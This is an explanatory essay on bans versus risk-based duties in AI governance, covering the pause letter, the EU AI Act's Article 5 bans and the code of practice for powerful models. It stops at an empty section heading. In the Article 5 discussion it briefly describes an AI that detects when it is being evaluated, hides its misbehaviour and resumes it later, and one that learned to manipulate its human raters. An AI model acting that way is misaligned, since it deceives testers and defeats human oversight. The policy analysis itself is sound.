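# Bans versus risk-based obligations in AI governance proposals, 2023–2025

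## What is the difference between banning an act and regulating its risk?

A government can ban a dangerous activity, or it can allow the activity and require those who do it to keep the risk low. Proposals made between 2023 and 2025 for governing advanced AI took both approaches. Some lawmakers and campaigners wanted to ban certain acts, including particular uses of AI and the building of superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Others would let companies build such systems if they tested and secured their models and reported accidents, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

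Supporters of the same proposal can disagree about whether it is a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and until the public wants it. A signatory writing in Asia Times called this "a global ban". Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both descriptions are defensible, because everyday speech has no good name for a ban with conditions for ending it.

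### Four kinds of rule

A prohibition, or ban, forbids an act whatever the actor's own estimate of the risk. The Delaney Clause of 1960 is an unusually pure example from US food law. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from authorising any food or colour additive that induces cancer in humans or animals. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it was revoking its authorisation of Red No. 3, a dye found in sweets and cakes, after petitioners pointed to two studies in which male rats developed cancer at high doses. The agency did not believe that the dye endangered people, because the cancer arose through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, people typically consume far less of the dye, and it found no scientific support for claims of a human risk. The clause still required the FDA to revoke the authorisation. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to take the dye out of food,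 and a year longer for medicines.

A risk-based obligation allows the act but requires assessment, safeguards or reporting in proportion to its risk. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its steps for managing risk from established safety standards. A company decides what level of risk it will accept, looks for possible sources of harm, estimates their likelihood and severity, compares the result with the level it chose, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear reactors have duties of this kind. Part 53, the licensing route that the NRC (2026), the US nuclear regulator, issued in March 2026, has graded security requirements and gives operators some freedom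 in design where risk analyses support it.

Another form is the conditional prohibition, which forbids an act unless or until the actor or the world meets a stated safety condition. For example, nobody may switch on the same reactor without a licence. The rule's practical effect depends almost entirely on the condition. The rule amounts to an entry requirement if any competent firm can meet the condition, but it is a ban for as long as nobody knows how to meet it.

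Where the condition is a number, the rule may be a probability cap, which forbids an activity if its chance of causing a defined harm over a defined period exceeds a stated maximum. In the United States, under the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may launch a rocket only if the chance of a casualty is no more than one in a million for any individual member of the public, and the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole is no more than one in ten thousand. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a stricter example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some official numbers are goals rather than caps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, but in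 older guidance it told staff not to use its safety goals to decide specific licences.

Bans and risk-based obligations both rest on a judgement of risk. Legislators who ban an act make that judgement once, in advance, for everybody, so a developer gains nothing by producing excellent safety evidence. Under a risk-based obligation, the developer makes the judgement again for each product, so the outcome depends heavily on its candour and on what it can measure. Measurement is currently a weak point. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has yet specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

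Prohibition is the exception in most fields. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They argue for one on superintelligence because they think that a failure could kill everyone and that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system safe. Someone who doubts either claim has much less reason to give up case-by-case judgement in favour of a ban.

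### Seven questions to put to any rule

Calling a rule a ban or a duty settles little about its effect. Its answers to seven questions settle more.

1. What does it govern? A rule can attach to a use, a model, a capability or an amount of computing. British ministers in 2022 preferred to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount. The choice decides how enforcement works. To enforce a ban on a capability, someone has to test models before release, whereas a ban on a use needs someone to catch the user. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no leading AI developer of their own, and found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with a system as on what a system can do.

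2. What triggers it? Koessler and colleagues compare three triggers. Training compute is easy to measure and even to forecast, but is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide and take more work to test. Estimated risk is what regulators actually care about, and the estimates are still highly unreliable.

3. What satisfies it? A launch operator has a figure to meet. An AI developer may have to run tests, write a document, or persuade an official that the remaining risk is acceptable.

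4. Who must prove what? The launch operator has to show, with statistically valid analysis, that its rocket is safe enough. For Red No. 3, evidence of cancer in rats was enough to end the argument. Where evidence is thin, as it is for the worst risks from AI, this question can decide the outcome alone: if developers must prove safety, doubt stops a model, and if regulators must prove danger, doubt lets it through.

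5. What are the exceptions? Some sit inside definitions. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Others are whole sectors, and military systems are the usual one.

6. What is the penalty? Often there is none. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI systems have power to act on what they find.

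7. How does it end? The Delaney Clause has no expiry date. A moratorium may run for a fixed time, or until a lifting condition comes true, meaning whatever must be the case before the ban ends. A bill announced in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt AI data centres until "strong national safeguards" exist, which leaves a good deal of room for argument about when that is.

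### Compute, capability and superintelligence

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 950 years to reach 3×10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would need about five weeks.

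A threshold for training compute can trigger either a ban or a duty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute rules and finds that all of them count operations during training and none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model, even though how people run a model affects what it can do.

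Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* classifies a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, since a model trained with more compute than this can be narrow and one trained with less can be general.

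A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability that triggers further safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which state the abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model reaches each threshold. A threshold is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who can access the model and how good the safeguards are.

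Definitions of superintelligence vary. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Scher and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition well before the second, so a ban that used the first would apply earlier.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

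The first of these proposals to reach a wide public combined a ban with risk-based regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that now lists 31,810 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, which are ordinary risk-based measures.

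The pause proposed in the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was incomplete as a rule. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and named no exceptions or penalty. It set a minimum length for the pause but did not say whether labs could resume if the safety protocols were unfinished. It also set a strict standard of proof, that systems following the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Its footnote cites a much milder precedent, a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which allows reasonable risks. The labs did not adopt the pause, and no government imposed one.

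Both bans and risk-based measures followed. Later in 2023, hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, and at a summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). By then a new American administration had ordered a plan centred on US leadership and removing barriers to AI development. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models followed on 10 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial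 Intelligence in the European Union*, and the legal duties of those models' providers began on 2 August. California passed its own law on the most advanced models the same year. The superintelligence statement came out on 22 October 2025, the same day as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and set conditions rather than a time limit, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a pause of months.

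### An invented model

Rules written in such different terms are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model, Model K, with 3×10^25 FLOP of compute and sells it in the EU and the United States. That amount is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence, puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 3.4×10^25 FLOP, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. Model K is more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because better algorithms and data keep improving what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. It outperforms most experts in several fields, but not in all.

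Model K's developer estimates that the model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 1 percent. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the estimate rests on expert judgement and on guesses about who will use the model and for what. A careful expert could defend a number ten times higher or lower. The developer knows Model K's training compute almost exactly and its capabilities fairly well, but knows very little about its risk.

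## What does the EU AI Act forbid outright, and how absolute are the bans?

The EU AI Act sorts AI by level of risk. It leaves most systems alone, requires some to disclose that they are AI, and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 5 forbids a short list of practices, but few of these bans are absolute. Most contain a test of harm or a set of exceptions, and the bans that the EU added in 2026 depend partly on how good a company's safeguards are.

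### The original list

The original Article 5, as it stands in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, has eight bans.

| What Article 5 forbids | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
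| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated part of life |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
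| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Leaves out the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three listed purposes, with prior authorisation |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act banned only manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live identification by police. The other four bans came later, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study. The study credits digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

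The ban on scraping faces is the closest in the list to the Delaney Clause. It makes no exception for scraping that hurts nobody or for a database that serves a good cause. Any leeway comes from the definitions, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to those. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they contain well over a hundred pages of worked examples. They treat a tool that searches for one criminal, or for the victims of a trafficking ring, as targeted and therefore lawful under Article 5. They also say that a company cannot get round the ban by scraping one group of people after another until it has everybody. But it may scrape millions of faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because such a model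 does not recognise anyone.

### Harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulation covers selling an AI system, putting it into service or using it, but only if three conditions are met. First, the system must use subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Second, the technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

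The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI does not require intent. As the European Commission reads the text, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or one that learned during training to manipulate its human raters for a better score.

The harm requirement is a risk test, because "reasonably likely" refers to probability and "significant" to severity. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests judging severity by how many people the harm affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Suicide, serious illness and heavy financial loss will count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually will not.

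Some of the examples show that, under this test, much the same technique may be allowed in one case and banned in another, depending on the expected harm. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking is allowed even if quitting makes them miserable for a while, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. A well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water is banned if they could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. A company may make an AI companion warm and humanlike to keep people talking, but not in a way that is likely to leave them seriously dependent or suicidal.

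Whether a practice is prohibited can also depend on the provider's precautions. The European Commission considers it relevant whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. For instance, a chatbot that states falsehoods by accident may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users of its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections. Without those precautions, the same lapse could be unlawful, so the prohibition works like a risk-based obligation in this respect.

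### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The ban on emotion recognition does not depend on proof of harm. An employer who uses AI to read the moods of staff breaks it even if the staff are content and the employer can show that no one was harmed. Legislators made that judgement in advance partly because they doubted the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also thought workers and students had too little power to refuse their employers and schools.

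The European Commission limits the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice, posture and typing rhythm, so software that judges the tone of a written message is not covered. Detecting a newsreader's smile does not count as emotion recognition unless the system concludes that the newsreader is happy. Pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects when a pilot or driver is tired.

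Whether the ban on emotion recognition applies depends on the setting as well as the technology. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees', even with the same software. "Workplace" also covers job applicants, and "education institutions" covers candidates for admission. The ban does not prevent someone from choosing to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but it does prohibit a school from requiring its pupils to use the app.

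The Commission wants authorities to read the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Medical use means a therapeutic use of a certified medical device, such as one that helps an employee with autism. It does not include general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression, which many employers would probably describe as a health measure. Safety means the protection of life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer could measure the anxiety or concentration of people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals, but could not use the readings to assess their performance.

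Even a use that fits an exception must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the employer should first consider whether something less intrusive would work. The exceptions therefore include a risk test, although the ban itself does not. Systems that fall outside the ban are usually classed as high-risk, and their providers must meet the Act's ordinary duties of assessment and oversight.

One of the guidelines' concessions is harder to reconcile with the text of Article 5. A stadium may scan its crowd for aggression, and the scan will inevitably pick up working stewards and security staff. The European Commission treats this as outside the ban because employees are not the system's main target, provided the operator takes steps to avoid screening them and makes sure they do not suffer for it. Article 5 makes no exception for incidental readings.

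### Live identification by police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 5 forbids its live use in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The article does not ban the sale of such systems, and data protection law instead governs their use by shops and other private users.

Police may still use live identification where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect, if the offence is listed in an annex to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

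Suppose that police believe an abducted child is in a railway station. They can use live identification to search for the child only if their country has passed a law allowing it for this purpose. The exceptions do not apply automatically, so a government that dislikes the technology can choose not to pass such a law. The police must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. They then need permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must be satisfied on objective evidence that the search is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people it targets. In an emergency, the police may start before registering the system or getting permission, but they must request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the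 identity of the person they are looking for, and no decision that harms someone legally may be based on its output alone.

This is a conditional prohibition, closer to a licensing requirement than to an outright ban. Its conditions include an explicit risk assessment. Before using the system, the authorities must weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm that would follow if they did *not* use it against the consequences for everyone whose face the cameras scan. Most risk assessments in AI governance cover only the danger of going ahead.

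The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency can therefore use live identification to gather intelligence without meeting any of these conditions. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, so it covers a private contractor working for the agency but not a police force investigating ordinary crime.

### Penalties and enforcement

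A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with sales of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 700 million. These are the highest fines in the Act, and the European Commission says that because they are so severe, authorities should interpret the scope of the bans narrowly. However, it also recommends reading "emotion" broadly and the exceptions narrowly, which widens the bans.

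The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but nobody could impose a fine for the first six months. No authorities were in place to monitor compliance, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) also postponed formal adoption of the guidelines on the bans until translations were ready. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all EU languages to 29 July 2025.

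Enforcement became possible on 2 August 2025. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain. In cross-border cases, the Commission can end up deciding whether the practice is prohibited, which should help keep national interpretations consistent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* nonetheless describes the system as highly fragmented and decentralised.

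The EU centralised part of the Act's enforcement in 2026 through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office can enter premises, examine records, order a company to provide access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. It must publish any decision that a company has broken the rules, along with any fine. For the leading chatbot companies, which mostly build their products on their own models, this replaces the national authorities with a single supervisor.

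### The bans added in 2026

The same amendment added the first new bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The prohibition resulted directly from a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament pressed for it, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). In March, Bertuzzi's *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (2026) reported that national governments had added it to their negotiating position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole proposal. Parliament and the governments had a provisional deal by early May, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

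The amendment began as an effort to simplify the Act. It extended the list of bans but postponed the duties on high-risk systems, a large body of risk-based obligations, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legislators evidently found it easier to agree that a particular use was wrong than to agree on how to run a general system of assessment.

The new bans are less absolute than their opening words, which forbid anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates the material in question. A further paragraph narrows the bans and treats providers in two different ways.

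If a provider intends its system to make such material, the ban applies regardless of the system's safeguards. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is a clear example. Images of adults are exempt if the person depicted has explicitly consented, and the provider of a system meant for consensual images needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

Most providers have no such intention, and they break the ban only if two conditions are met. First, the system's design, training or capabilities must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safety measures to prevent that reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A general image generator that meets the first condition is therefore lawful only if it has these safeguards.

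This combines a ban with a duty of care. The amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before an EU law's articles, justify the rule as proportionate partly because it only requires these providers to take "reasonable and adequate" measures. Possible measures listed in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports.

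The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The recital, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, is less strict and treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. A company whose filters stop 999 attempts in 1,000 would have a decent argument under the recital and a weaker one under the article. If the courts follow the recital, the standard will also change over time, unlike an absolute ban, because a filter that is state of the art in 2026 may be inadequate two years later.

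People and firms that use a system break the ban only if they use it in order to make the material, including by getting round a provider's safeguards. They do not break it if the system produces the material by accident, or if they use a badly protected image generator for something lawful.

### Powerful models and catastrophic risk

None of the ten bans concerns catastrophic risk, and none prohibits building a powerful model. The original recitals justify the list on grounds of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, and describe its targets as manipulation, exploitation and social control. Those concerns apply more readily to a government that scores its citizens than to an accident or weapon that kills many people. The Act addresses large-scale harm from advanced models elsewhere, through duties on the companies that develop them.

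Banning the building of superintelligence under Article 5 would take more than adding an item to its list of prohibited practices, because the article covers systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, so a treaty that forbids a training run would ban something Article 5 deliberately leaves out. The European Commission gives the example of developers, who are free to experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. The 2026 amendment takes the same approach. According to its recitals, the new bans should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

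The example in the guidelines closest to the worries of AI safety researchers is a deceptive system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and thinks Article 5 may prohibit it if significant harm is reasonably likely. The example does not fit the legal text easily, because the ban requires a person whose decision the system has distorted. Here that would presumably be the tester, who approves a system that would have failed if it had behaved as usual during the test. A court might accept that reading, but it would be a bold one, since the Commission says in the same guidelines that authorities should interpret the provision narrowly.

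With little change in wording, legislators could extend the 2026 bans to forbid, for example, the sale of any model that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably gives serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Compliance would be much harder to check, because a tester can see whether an image generator has produced a forbidden picture but cannot safely find out whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

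Article 5 starts to affect the developer of Model K when the company sells a product. It does not limit the model's training compute or capabilities. The bans cover both general-purpose and specialised systems, and the European Commission expects a provider to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in its terms. If the company offers Model K as a chatbot, it must guard against harmful manipulation. If the chatbot can also make realistic images, it has needed adequate protection against sexual deepfakes since 2 December 2026. The AI Office would supervise the company's compliance with both requirements.

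In some cases, only the customer would be in breach. If an employer feeds webcam footage to Model K to find out which staff are unhappy, the employer breaks the ban on emotion recognition, and a national authority would normally handle the case. The developer often cannot know where customers use such a feature, so it can mostly rely on its terms and instructions, though it is expected to act if it learns of the misuse.

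The developer's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe has almost no bearing on whether Article 5 applies. Few people would call those odds "reasonably likely", although the guidelines give no figure. More importantly, the harm must result from one of the listed practices. If Model K gave accurate instructions to someone who already wanted to build a weapon, it would not have manipulated or deceived that person, so Article 5 would not apply even if the true chance were ten times higher.

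## What must developers of the most powerful models do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act allows companies to train and sell even the most capable general-purpose models, but requires them to look for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act sets no level of danger at which a model becomes illegal. Most of the large developers have also signed a code of practice, in which they promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks exceed the limits that each developer sets for itself.

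### Which models the duties cover

The duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

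Comparing a new model with the best existing ones is slow and open to dispute, so legislators added a simpler test. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission must update that figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated in July 2026.

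The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a developer that stops at 9×10^24 FLOP may still face the duties. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the learned values that make up a model), the training data and the training compute. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending a formal alert.

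Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the deadline can fall before training begins. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model anyway.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the test. The Act allows this only in exceptional cases, and the argument must be based on the model's specific characteristics. One plausible case is a model that used a huge amount of compute but learned little because its training went badly. If the developer does not substantiate its argument sufficiently, the Commission must reject it. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer if the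 model is above the threshold and on the Commission if it is below.

A company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets.

### The four duties

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

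For models with systemic risk, the law adds four duties, which are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
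- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate is the most important of these duties and also the vaguest. Reducing a risk slightly and almost eliminating it are both mitigation in the ordinary sense. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, or what a company should do if it cannot reduce the risk far enough.

A code of practice fills in some of that detail. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard would be legally presumed to comply. The code gives weaker protection because, by its own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that uses neither must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the duties.

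### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns catastrophic risk. Outside experts led the working groups that drafted the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer well known for his warnings about advanced AI.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. A year later, the European Commission's *The Commissions’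 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still described the signatories as most of the relevant companies. Companies that did not sign are still bound by Article 55, but they have not promised to follow the Code's procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

### How a signatory assesses a model

A signatory must first adopt a safety framework that sets out what risk it will accept. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier, as the company defines its tiers, than any of its existing models. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

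The company then fully assesses each model at least once before selling it. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a given date or amount of training compute.

Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks. The first three are that a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, enable large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The fourth is loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The Code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include major accidents, threats to privacy and concentration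 of power.

To analyse a risk, the company tests what the model can do and tends to do, and works out how harm could follow. Its tests must include open-ended ones, because a fixed list of questions will miss abilities nobody thought to ask about. Under Measure 3.4, the company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

The Code allows risk estimates to be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. One of its examples combines a percentage range for the probability with a range of damage in euros. Another is a table entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a third is a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". This flexibility is understandable because so little is known about these probabilities, but it makes the estimates hard to compare, since one company's "unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 and another's 1 in 10,000.

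### How it decides what is acceptable

Measure 4.1 has the developer divide each risk into tiers, which serve as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. For biological weapons, a company might put a model that explains textbook biology in a low tier and one that can coach a novice through most of the laboratory work in a high tier. The developer may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, it can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

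The company must also add a safety margin to its criteria to allow for abilities the model may gain after the assessment, abilities the tests may have missed, and safeguards that may fail or be bypassed. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and does not specify its size.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. They must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

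This promise is a conditional prohibition. A signatory that judged its model's risks unacceptable and released it anyway would break the Code, however profitable or beneficial the model might be. The promise also applies earlier than the bans in Article 5, because it covers development as well as sale. A signatory that concluded halfway through training that it could not control the result would have to stop until it could.

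But a developer that signs the Code chooses its own risk limit and then judges whether it has met it, whereas a regulator sets the casualty limit for the rocket operator in the first section. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both keep their commitments. A company with a high tolerance for risk might never find that the prohibition applied to it.

The Code does restrict that freedom. A company must write its criteria into the framework, justify them, and record how and why it changes them later. In a report on each model, it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and who influenced the decision. The report must include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If no independent outsider took part in the testing, the company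 must justify that too. The AI Office could use this information to expose a careless assessment or a criterion that no serious expert would defend.

The report alone would not let the Office act before the model goes on sale, because the company only has to supply it by the time of release. With the Office's agreement, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office does not have to approve the model first, so a developer can act on its own judgement and defend it afterwards. A regulator could still have the company cut off access to a model that customers reach over the internet. A recall will not retrieve copies of a model if the company has published its parameters for download.

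The Code also lets a company skip certain steps, such as giving outside evaluators free access, if a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code existed, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This spares companies from repeating work on minor releases, but it treats models that nobody assessed under the Code as safe enough.

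### Security and incident reports

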